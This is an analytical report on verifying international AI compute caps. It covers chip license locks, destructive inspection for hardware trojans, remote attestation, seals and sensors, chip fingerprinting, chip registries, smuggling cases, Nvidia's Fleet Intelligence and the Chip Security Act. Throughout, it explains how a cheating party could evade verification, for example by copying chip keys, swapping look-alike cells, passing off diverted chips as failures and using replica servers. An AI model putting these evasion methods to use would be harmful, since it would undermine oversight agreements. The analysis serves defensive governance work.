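None of the four designs appears to exist as a complete, working license lock, so outsiders have had nothing to test. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures a chip's power use. The H100's secure boot and IBM's sealed devices are real products, but their makers designed them for other purposes.

Petrie wants independent researchers to attack a firmware lock before anyone relies on it. A chip manufacturer might prefer a cheap mechanism that causes its customers little trouble, and might not look very hard for flaws.

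Public statements also don't show clearly what manufacturers could build. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing and did not respond when journalists asked about it. Foster's account concerns tracking, which does not by itself stop a chip from working, so it is only weak evidence that Nvidia could build a license lock.

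## Checking that the lock is present and has not been tampered with

A lock restrains a chip only if the factory built the lock as designed and nobody has altered it since. Nobody can open a leading-edge chip, compare its circuits with the design to confirm this, and close it again.

### Inspecting a chip destroys it

A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), sharp enough X-ray images currently require a synchrotron (a large particle accelerator), and infrared images show too little detail. Laboratories therefore grind or etch the chip down and photograph it with an electron microscope.

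Destructive inspection gives the Verifier detailed knowledge of one chip, but it doesn't show whether other chips are the same. According to Harack and colleagues, no known method can prove that two chips are identical. A factory could put working locks in most chips and disabled locks in a few, and dozens of clean inspections would not rule that out.

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well such an inspection finds deliberate changes. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, labeled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. One group made ten changes to the design files for each chip, and another looked for them without knowing where they were. Each change added or replaced one standard cell, a ready-made block of transistors that performs a simple logical operation. The first group altered the design files because nobody could rebuild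 the finished chips, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. This produces the same kind of mismatch between design and chip.

The searchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip, took thousands of images of the lowest layer and lined them up with the design. They then used software to look for cells in places where the design had only filler, and for cells that differed from others of the same type.

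| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes and had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. All three changes they missed were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip, where a hair or speck of dust could hide a row of cells.

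That is a good result for chips of this size, but AI chips are far larger and have smaller features. The area imaged on the 28-nanometer chip was slightly less than one square millimeter, whereas an H100 measures about 814 square millimeters. At the same pace, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image one layer of an H100, and longer to capture its smaller features. If the lock were all in one place, the Verifier would need to image only that part, but Petrie's design scatters thousands of locks across the chip, so the Verifier would have to image nearly all of it.

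Better microscopes would not solve every detection problem. Dorschel and colleagues analyzed the same images with a new method and found all the replaced cells, including the three missed earlier, but the method raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometer chip. They also found that some cells with different functions look almost exactly alike. Five such pairs on the 28-nanometer chip were indistinguishable. In most of these pairs, one cell passes a bit on unchanged and the other flips it.

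Dorschel and colleagues used such a pair to alter the design of a small processor. Swapping just two cells made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges, though they did not manufacture the altered version. A license check, like a privilege check, ends in a yes or a no, so a few swapped cells might disable it too. Petrie's design would require more swaps, but someone with access to the factory's files could repeat the same swap in every lock.

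Designers can prevent this attack by avoiding the cells that look alike. In the 28-nanometer version of the processor, excluding nine types of cell increased the chip's area by only 0.013 percent. A Verifier could reasonably demand this precaution for any lock. The precaution would not stop a factory from making subtler changes, such as altering the chemical treatment of the transistors, and Dorschel and colleagues see no practical defense against an attacker with unlimited control of production.

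Both studies also assume that the original design can be trusted. *ZTEE*, from the blockchain company Flashbots, points out that comparing chips with one another would not reveal a flaw the designer put in all of them. Inspectors therefore need a design file they can trust, and chip companies guard those files closely. Harack and colleagues expect companies and their governments to resist joint supervision of leading-edge production for the same reason.

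A small guarantee processor would be easier to check, because laboratories can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features. Flashbots estimates that making a chip at 130 nanometers instead of 28 could cost 20 times as much and make it five to ten times worse in speed or power use. That might be acceptable for a processor that only checks licenses, but not for one that handles all the data entering an AI chip.

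### How many chips to destroy

Since the Verifier cannot examine every chip, it has to take a random sample. Let *f* be the share of chips that someone has altered, *q* the chance that examining an altered chip reveals the change, and *a* the risk the Verifier accepts of missing every altered chip. Each sample then exposes the cheating with probability *fq*, and the chance that *n* samples all fail to expose it is (1 − *fq*)^*n*. Setting this equal to *a* gives the number of samples:

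**n = ln(a) ÷ ln(1 − fq)**

The table shows the result for an accepted risk of 5 percent. The last column assumes that an examination finds half of the alterations, the rate Puschner and colleagues achieved for replaced cells at 28 nanometers.

| Altered share of the chips | Samples if q = 1 | Samples if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 59,914 |

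If a chip costs $30,000, destroying 2,995 of them costs about $90 million, which is only 0.3 percent of the value of a million chips.

The right sample size again depends on the cap. If 1 percent of a million chips had been altered, those 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach a cap of 10^27 operations. The Verifier would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them with 299 samples. Under a cap of 10^24, even eighty altered chips could exceed the limit within a year. Because they make up only 0.008 percent of the million, the Verifier would have to destroy about 37,000 chips to have the same chance of finding one.

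Factories project a chip's circuit pattern onto silicon through masks, which work like stencils, so an altered mask affects every chip made with it. The Verifier could detect such a change by examining a few chips made with each set of masks. To alter only a few chips, a cheater would need a separate set of masks, which is very expensive, or would have to edit finished chips one by one. Petrie and Aarne see a similar advantage in putting the guarantee processor on the main chip, because it would then be hard to divert some chips before they received it. Locks added after manufacture need extra supply-chain security.

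The formula works only if the Verifier chooses the samples at random from the whole stock, the Prover cannot swap them on the way to the laboratory, and the laboratory has some chance of seeing the alteration. If an altered cell looks identical to an unaltered one, *q* is zero and no sample is large enough to reveal the tampering.

Sampling is also unsuitable when a single altered device can defeat the whole scheme. Harack and colleagues give the example of one rigged device inside a pod's security boundary, which might give an outsider access to large amounts of unencrypted data. The issuer's signing module is an even clearer case, since one rigged module could license any number of chips. The parties need to supervise the production and custody of such devices from the start.

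### Copied keys

A chip can match its design and still be untrustworthy, because copying its private key leaves no visible mark. Manufacturers commonly generate this key on another machine and then write it into the chip, so whoever runs that machine can keep a copy. According to Flashbots, as many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging and testing. Any of them might also extract the key if the chip is still unprotected.

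Flashbots' preferred remedy is for the chip to generate its own key from electrical noise, ideally after it has reached its operator. The parties could do this during installation, with inspectors watching the chip create its key, recording the matching public key and sealing the chip in place. Flashbots would combine this method with a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a second key from tiny manufacturing differences. If the circuit is well made, opening the chip to read the second key should destroy that key.

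### Signed reports from running chips

Once the chips are in use, remote attestation is an inexpensive way to catch an owner who has installed unapproved firmware or returned to a flawed version. The signed report it produces reveals little that the Prover would want to keep secret if it covers only the firmware. If the report also identified the software, a rival might learn from it what the chips were doing.

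Research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access can undermine attestation on current hardware. A Prover who owns the building has that access. It could copy a chip's key to another machine and use that machine to respond to attestation requests while the original chip ran without a license. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) names focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might be able to extract such keys.

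A valid report therefore proves only that somebody has the key. To treat it as evidence about the chip, the Verifier also needs to know that nobody has had enough unobserved time with the chip to copy the key. If the cameras fail for a day, inspecting the chip afterward may not reveal whether someone copied the key. The safest response would be for inspectors to check the chip for tampering and then watch it generate a new key.

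Frequent pings make it harder to get unobserved time with a chip. The Verifier sends each chip a random challenge, which the chip signs and returns. If this happens every few seconds, an engineer cannot unplug a chip and work on it without causing a gap in the responses. But pings depend on the same key as attestation, so anyone who already has a copy of the key can answer in the chip's place. Harack and colleagues would therefore also supervise the supply chain and installation.

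Pings also reveal more than firmware reports do. They show when each chip is switched on, and the delay before each reply shows the maximum distance at which the chip could be. A military might refuse to disclose either. Because pings need a permanent connection, they do not work at air-gapped sites.

License renewals can serve as a slower kind of ping. If a chip has to request each license, every request shows that it is still present, and Harack and colleagues suggest that a late request could immediately trigger an inspection. This reveals no extra information because the issuer receives the requests anyway. However, the Prover could choose to remove a chip just after renewing a weekly license, which would leave almost seven days before the next request is due.

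The signal is clearest if the allowance expires on a fixed date. If the chip counts clock cycles instead, an idle chip may not need to renew for months, and a chip with licenses written in advance can load them without contacting anyone.

### Seals, cameras and visits

Because the Prover has physical control of the chips, the Verifier needs physical evidence too. Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for verification if nobody can tamper with many devices without leaving evidence. Ansari takes a similar view and compares this standard to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors use seals and cameras at nuclear sites. Petrie and Aarne would require a self-disabling enclosure only for promises about future use.

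Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and photographs as a low-tech way to identify chips. An inspector could seal a device by spreading the glitter over a seam or screw and photographing the random pattern, then compare it with a new photograph months later. The pattern is very hard to reproduce, so a difference would suggest that someone had opened the device. The seal reveals nothing about the Prover's work, but it cannot detect a software attack, and the Verifier learns of a break only at the next inspection.

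Cameras and other sensors can reveal tampering sooner. Harack and colleagues propose overlapping systems with ordinary and infrared cameras, microphones, radar and accelerometers. These could show someone opening a server rack or moving a machine, without revealing what the chips were computing. Monitors at the doors could detect anyone bringing equipment in or taking it out. If each sensor had its own root of trust, a cheater would have to defeat several at once.

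Harack and colleagues believe that such monitoring need not harm the Prover's security if done correctly, but their examples show that this takes care. Someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from the chip, even if it encrypts its work. Averaging the measurements over longer periods avoids this danger but still reveals roughly how much computing takes place. Precise timestamps on sounds or electromagnetic pulses could help a rival work out where a military site is.

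People still have to visit. Harack and colleagues would use inspectors intensively when a site joins the scheme, to confirm what hardware it contains and how it is connected. Afterward, inspectors would return for three reasons:

- **Repairs and upgrades.** Opening a sealed machine gives the Prover its best excuse to handle the chips. An inspector who watches the work can catch a swapped part or an extra device, and then replace the seal.
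- **Random inspections.** The Prover cannot predict which machines the inspectors will examine, so it risks exposure wherever it tampers.
- **Challenge inspections.** The Verifier chooses a particular site because something there looks suspicious. This could expose tampering that a random visit would probably miss.

An inspector walking through a data center would see the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, but Harack and colleagues think human senses are very unlikely to pick up highly sensitive information. Challenge inspections are riskier for the Prover because a rival might request one to look at something unrelated to AI. The parties can limit this risk by setting detailed rules on access, and a state can reduce it by keeping AI chips away from weapons and other military secrets.

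Inspectors cannot examine millions of chips every month, but they can check a sample, using the same formula as the laboratory to choose its size. Checking a seal does not damage the chip, so the sample can be large. If each seal takes five minutes, one inspector can check 2,995 seals in about 250 hours, or roughly six weeks of work.

### Twenty silent chips a day

Pings, late renewals and sensors share a weakness, which is that AI chips often fail for innocent reasons. If 9 percent of chips fail in a year, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 25 newly silent chips a day. The 9 percent rate comes from Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, which extrapolated from Meta's training of Llama 3. In 54 days, the 16,384 H100s on that job had 148 failures of the chips themselves and 72 of their memory.

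*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives more recent data from a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips, which had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78 percent of them. If each server holds eight chips, a common arrangement, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 29 interruptions a day, 22 of them from hardware. Only about nine of those would come from faults in the AI chips or their memory.

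If each of the 22 hardware failures took down a whole server, about 180 chips, rather than 22, would stop answering every day. Other figures suggest that failures may also be more frequent. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) repeats an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, which would mean about 65 to 165 failures a day in a cluster that size if the rates applied to individual chips.

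Many interruptions end quickly. *Leto* (2026) reports that across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a separate study of 256 chips, restarting could resolve 73 percent. If these shares held for the 29 daily interruptions, 8 to 22 of them would need more than a restart.

The Verifier should ask for a new attestation report after every silence, even one of a few minutes, because some attacks happen during such a pause. Petrie and Aarne describe one in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature on its firmware, so that it accepts unauthorized firmware. The attack requires the chip to restart, and from a distance this restart would look like any other. The Verifier should also use seals to keep people away from the chip's power supply.

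Longer silences are too common to serve as evidence of cheating. If the Prover tampered with one chip a day while another 22 failed on their own, an inspector who investigated one of that day's silent chips at random would have about a 4 percent chance of picking the tampered one.

The annual total would not reveal a small theft either. At 22 failures a day, the site would average about 8,000 a year, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 90. The Prover could falsely report 80 extra chips as broken and use them at a hidden site to reach 10^24 operations in a year. Changes in workload or the age of the chips would make the theft even harder to notice.

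Harack and colleagues recommend comparing pings with other information, such as records of power use and network traffic. A chip that stops answering but still draws full power warrants a prompt visit, while one that draws no power may have failed or been removed.

The most reliable solution is to account for each dead chip. The Prover would leave it in its sealed position until an inspector arrived to confirm its identity and either destroy it or supervise its repair. A dead chip cannot sign a message, so the inspector would need to identify it by a physical mark such as the glitter pattern. Repairs need particular attention because a chip sent away might not come back, and *ReviveMoE* notes that many of the failures at IBM require work by the vendor.

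This workload is manageable. If inspecting each dead chip took half an hour, 22 a day would take 11 hours. A million chips with the same failure rate would require about 14 inspectors working eight-hour shifts. Weekly visits would be more convenient for both sides, as long as cameras watched the dead chips between visits. The Prover would have to reveal how often its hardware broke down, which is commercially sensitive but unlikely to be a military secret.

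### Identifying chips by their physical differences

If a key can be stolen, the Verifier might identify a chip by something harder to copy. No two chips are exactly alike, even when made from the same masks, and software can measure some of the differences. Tee and Happel tested this on GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells.

A fingerprinting program makes the many processing units on a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, and the resulting list, which serves as the fingerprint, depends on tiny differences in timing. A number called a seed sets the delays in the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint from the same chip. The Verifier would record fingerprints for many secret seeds before the chip entered service. Later, it would send one of those seeds, have the chip run the race again and compare the results. The owner could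 not reuse saved answers because each check would use a new seed.

Tee and Happel ran the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of each ten runs as the registered record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8 percent of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, they identified every chip correctly.

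The perfect score comes from only 24 chips, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 98.5 to 100 percent. At the lower end, a single check of 100,000 chips would misidentify 1,500 of them, many times the number that fail in a day. Tee and Happel also have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same when chips age, change temperature, lose power or are transported.

The Verifier must record every fingerprint in advance, which limits how often it can use this test. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. With eight recorded runs per seed, a weekly check for five years would require about 1.7 hours of preparation for each chip. Hourly checks would require almost 12 days. Fingerprints are therefore better suited to occasional challenges than to constant pings.

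The Verifier would also want to know that the answer came from the right place, since the Prover could move the chip and forward the seed to it. A long delay would reveal this only if the program always took the same time to run. If its running time varied by 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, the chip could be about 2,900 kilometers away by optical fiber and the Verifier couldn't tell the extra delay from normal variation. The Prover might gain a similar margin by making the program run faster. The Prover might also simulate the chip well enough to answer without it, a possibility that Tee and Happel say needs adversarial testing.

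Other work supports the idea on even smaller samples. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports a method that distinguished two GPUs of the same model every time by measuring how long different parts of each GPU took to reach its memory cache. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found that a similar fingerprint stayed stable under heavy load, but tested it on two GPUs of different models. The rounding differences reported in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) are too coarse for this purpose because they identify a GPU's model but not the individual chip.

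Even a perfect fingerprint would only replace the key as proof of identity. Someone might bypass the lock without changing the timing differences the program measures, so the Verifier would still need seals and inspections to show that the lock worked. The Verifier also needs a registered fingerprint to compare against, and it will not have one for a chip the Prover never declared.

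## Finding chips that were never in the scheme

Suppose a state declares 9.9 million AI chips, and every one passes every check on its license and lock. Those checks would give the same results whether the state owned 9.9 million chips or 10 million, so the Verifier needs other evidence of how many chips exist.

### One percent of ten million

If there are 10 million chips and the count misses 1 percent, 100,000 are unaccounted for. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had that many when it started work in 2024, and was then among the largest in the world. Clusters have grown since. Amazon said in October 2025 that the cluster it had built for Anthropic held nearly half a million of its own Trainium2 chips, which are somewhat slower than H100s.

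A hundred thousand H100s working together at 40 percent of their peak would reach 10^24 operations in about seven hours and 10^27 in nine and a half months. A cap of 10^27 therefore does not look safe with this many chips missing, though it did with only a thousand missing. To be sure that the Prover could not reach 10^27 within a year, the Verifier would have to account for all but about 80,000 chips, or 0.8 percent of the total. Under a cap of 10^24, it could miss only 80 chips, or one in 125,000.

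These are upper limits, because some of the missing chips will be broken or in warehouses, and others will belong to people with no connection to the Prover's government. But the Verifier cannot subtract those chips until it identifies them.

### Where unlisted chips come from

The largest group is probably chips sold before locks existed. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million frontier chips already in use would remain untraced. Some old chips could receive a lock later, but the owner of an unlisted chip has no reason to bring it in for one. Waiting for the chips to wear out is slow. If 9 percent failed each year and nobody repaired them, 62 percent would still work after five years.

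A state can also make its own chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that China's Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, well above Kessler's figure, and actual output in 2026 may differ from the plan. A 910C has roughly 80 percent of an H100's peak speed. If Huawei met its plan and 1 percent of the chips went to a secret project, those 6,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about six days.

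Few companies can make the machines that chip factories need, so the Verifier can look for hidden production by tracking those machines. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a US bill, the MATCH Act, that would limit sales and servicing of equipment from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Such export controls can make verification harder, because a country that cannot buy foreign machines has more reason to build its own, and the Verifier would have no foreign sales records for those.

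Even a factory's records can list the wrong customer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used front companies to obtain more than two million pieces of silicon for its AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. That is enough for about a million of Huawei's 910C chips, which contain two pieces each.

Less specialized processors pose a different problem because nobody could realistically register them all. On paper, six of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards do about as much arithmetic as one H100. Each has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and the cards lack the H100's fast links to other chips, so a large training run would need more than six for each H100. Still, a Prover might replace a thousand H100s with perhaps ten thousand gaming cards, a small fraction of the more than 30 million graphics cards that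 companies ship each year. The parties could exempt individual cards and require sellers to report bulk orders, but a patient buyer could avoid the reports by splitting the order among many shops.

### What is known about smuggling

Smuggling is the best real-world evidence of how easily AI chips can disappear from official records. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as journalists' accounts of particular deals. Even 10,000 chips would be more than enough for a training run of 10^24 operations.

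In July 2025, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to find that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the previous three months. If each chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, that would be about 20,000 chips.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which had allegedly passed many of them on to China. At $50,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips, though the prosecutors did not allege that all the servers went to China. They also said the group had used thousands of non-working replicas to make inspectors think the real servers were still in place. Inspectors could not have detected the missing servers just by counting boxes and reading labels.

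*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, after 11 hours of questioning in the House of Representatives, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and had not knowingly sold to anyone who would divert its chips.

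In his Senate testimony, Huang said that chips are diverted after Nvidia has sold them to computer manufacturers and the manufacturers have built them into systems for data centers and cloud companies. Asked about the final users, he replied, "obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A chip designer's sales records are therefore a poor guide to who holds a chip a year later.

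The smuggling cases show that a paper trail can be wrong by tens of thousands of chips, but they don't show how many chips a state could hide under a verification agreement. Smugglers have been evading American controls with the help of buyers who wanted the chips. Under an agreement, the Chinese government might help find hidden chips, or it might organize the concealment itself.

### Balancing the registry

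The remedy is a chip registry, a record of each AI chip's identity and of who is responsible for it. It would begin at the factory with a serial number and a public key for each chip, and every later owner would have to report a sale, a move or a breakdown. The Verifier could then compare the records with what inspectors find:

**Chips unaccounted for = opening stock + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips destroyed − chips found**

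Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for plutonium and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". They have long struggled with large plants. The Japanese reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 percent error would be 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them exactly instead of measuring liquids and powders. But errors can still come from false or missing records, and a Prover can cause those deliberately.

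Factory output is the best place to start because few companies make advanced chips. But every factory discards faulty chips, and its yield, the share that work, is a trade secret. Suppose a factory reports 10 million good chips at a yield of 70 percent when its real yield is 75 percent. It could divert more than 700,000 working chips and report them as waste. The Verifier could guard against this by having inspectors watch the destruction of faulty chips, or by checking the supply of parts. An H100, for example, has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. If memory makers sold enough for 11 million chips and the factories reported making 10 million, the Verifier would need an explanation for the difference.

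Inspectors who counted chips only in data centers would miss those that had been sold but not yet delivered. If factories ship 5 million chips a year and each takes two weeks to arrive, about 190,000 are in transit on any given day, almost twice the number in the 1 percent example. Inspectors could number and seal the crates at the factory and require the buyer to confirm each delivery, so that they would notice if a crate was late.

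Chips also leave the registry when owners report them dead. At an annual failure rate of 9 percent, owners of 10 million chips would write off 900,000 a year. If 5 percent of those reports were false, 45,000 working chips would leave the registry each year, unless inspectors checked every chip reported dead.

The opening stock is the least reliable figure in the calculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes locating the chips once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring factories, and then keeping them under observation. That can work well for chips made after monitoring begins. For older chips, the Verifier has to reconstruct years of sales, including sales by companies that have since closed. Any chip missing from the opening stock is also missing from every later calculation, so the accounts can balance even while that chip is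 running.

Inspectors can at least check that a registered chip is real. They could have a random sample of the chips inside a server sign a message and complete a demanding calculation, rather than rely on the server's label. An empty replica would fail both tests. A server with one working chip and seven dummies would probably pass a quick look but fail a test of all eight.

### What a fast reply proves

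Inspectors cannot visit every chip each month, so several proposals would have chips report their location over the internet. A chip inside a metal building may not receive satellite navigation signals, and its owner could fake them. A short signal delay is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

A server at a known location pings the chip and times the signed reply. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

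**Greatest possible distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds**

If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland. A reply after 25 milliseconds would be ambiguous, because the chip could be in Hainan or in Singapore on a slow connection. Only a fast reply is good evidence of where the chip is, because the owner can add delay but cannot remove it. Using several servers in different places narrows the area, since the chip must lie within the allowed distance of each one.

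The proof verifies a key rather than the chip itself, so if someone copied the key, a machine in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shanghai. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* names extraction of this key as the main security issue. Forwarding the challenge to Shanghai would work less well, because the delay would reveal the long trip. Checking a chip's physical fingerprint might expose a copied key, if that method proves reliable.

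This kind of check suits export controls, where the important fact is which country a chip is in, but two rival states need more precision. If a Prover moved chips from a declared data center to a hidden one five kilometers away, the round trip would take about 0.05 milliseconds longer, far less than the usual variation on the internet. The Verifier would learn only that the chips were still in the same region, as it expected. Low precision does have a political advantage, because a military could prove that its chips were in the country without revealing which building held them.

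Location checks cannot find an undeclared chip, because nobody knows to send it a challenge. They do make it harder to move a declared chip abroad unnoticed.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells chips with software that can do part of this. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of Nvidia products. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The results are meant for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool was previously optional.

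Nvidia's technical description presents the tool mainly as a way to manage large data centers. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program reports the chips' inventory, health and power use to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can read the server's settings but not change them, and its code is public. Once a day, or on request, the service also checks a signed report of each chip's firmware.

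The location feature is less well documented. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, which draws on Reuters, the software can estimate a chip's location by timing messages between the customer's system and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that this is about as accurate as locating a computer by its IP address, which usually identifies the right country but often the wrong city.

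For a Verifier, the tool has several gaps. Signed firmware reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can report an inventory, but it is unsigned, so a dishonest owner who controls the server could try to alter it. The tool covers a little over 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. Huang told the Senate that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept it. The reports go to Nvidia, so a Chinese Verifier would be relying on an American company to pass them on unchanged.

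The requirement could still expose some smuggling. If Nvidia knows that a company bought 5,000 chips and only 4,000 report, it knows where to send an inspector. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. However, Fleet Intelligence has no license or lock mechanism, so it does not stop a missing chip from working.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would make tracking compulsory by requiring exporters to ensure that someone can check whether an advanced AI chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The bill concerns location and inventory, not licenses that a chip needs to run. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

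The committee's version would let the Commerce Department decide which software, firmware, hardware or physical security measures to require, so the department could satisfy the law without any new technology in the chips. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. An earlier draft on file with the House Rules Committee would also have accepted periodic certificates from American companies that kept secure control of their own chips.

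Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the Act calls for "periodic" audit visits, which need not be random or unannounced, so a company could move equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but the alleged use of replica servers makes the concern serious. Rehman also objects to the deadline, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect. The Act then requires only techniques that are feasible at the time of enactment.

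The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that in July 2026 lawmakers were already moving to add it and two other export measures to the defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last one the package needed.

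A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on December 8, including new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Reuters). The bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it that week.

Even if it passes, the act would give a Verifier only part of a registry. It covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A Chinese Verifier would also want to know about the very large number of chips that stay in the United States. The act might be more useful as practice, since it would give manufacturers and auditors several years of experience in tracking chips from owner to owner.

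### Searching for undeclared data centers

If the registry misses some chips, the Verifier may still find the place where they run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this search as a separate task that covers both hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips. The difficulty of the search depends on the size of the site. The table assumes H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed and drawing 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the server and cooling.

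| H100s at the site | Electricity | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 79 years |
| 5,000 | 7 megawatts | 6 days | 16 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

A site with 100,000 chips needs as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can photograph the substation, rows of cooling equipment and months of construction that such a site usually requires. The Prover could disguise it as an ordinary data center or an aluminum smelter, but an analyst would at least have a site to investigate.

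Seven megawatts is far less conspicuous. A large factory can use that much, so 5,000 chips could run inside one without changing how it looks from above. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, but the Prover can release it into a river or hide it among the heat from furnaces. The grid operator would have a record of the power, but in many countries the state owns the grid operator. Sixteen chips fit in two servers in a basement, and neither imagery nor power records would distinguish them from a small business.

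False alarms also limit satellite searches. If a country has 50,000 industrial buildings large enough to hide a few thousand chips, and analysts wrongly flag 1 percent of them, they would have 500 innocent sites to investigate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods.

Procurement records may reveal medium-sized sites that can't be identified in images. Running 5,000 chips takes 625 standard servers, along with network switches, transformers and cooling equipment, at a total cost of perhaps $250 million. Foreign suppliers would have records of what they sold. A Prover could keep those records from revealing a site by buying from domestic suppliers, or by ordering extra equipment for a declared data center and sending some of it elsewhere. The most informative records are for parts with few other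 uses, such as the fastest optical cables.

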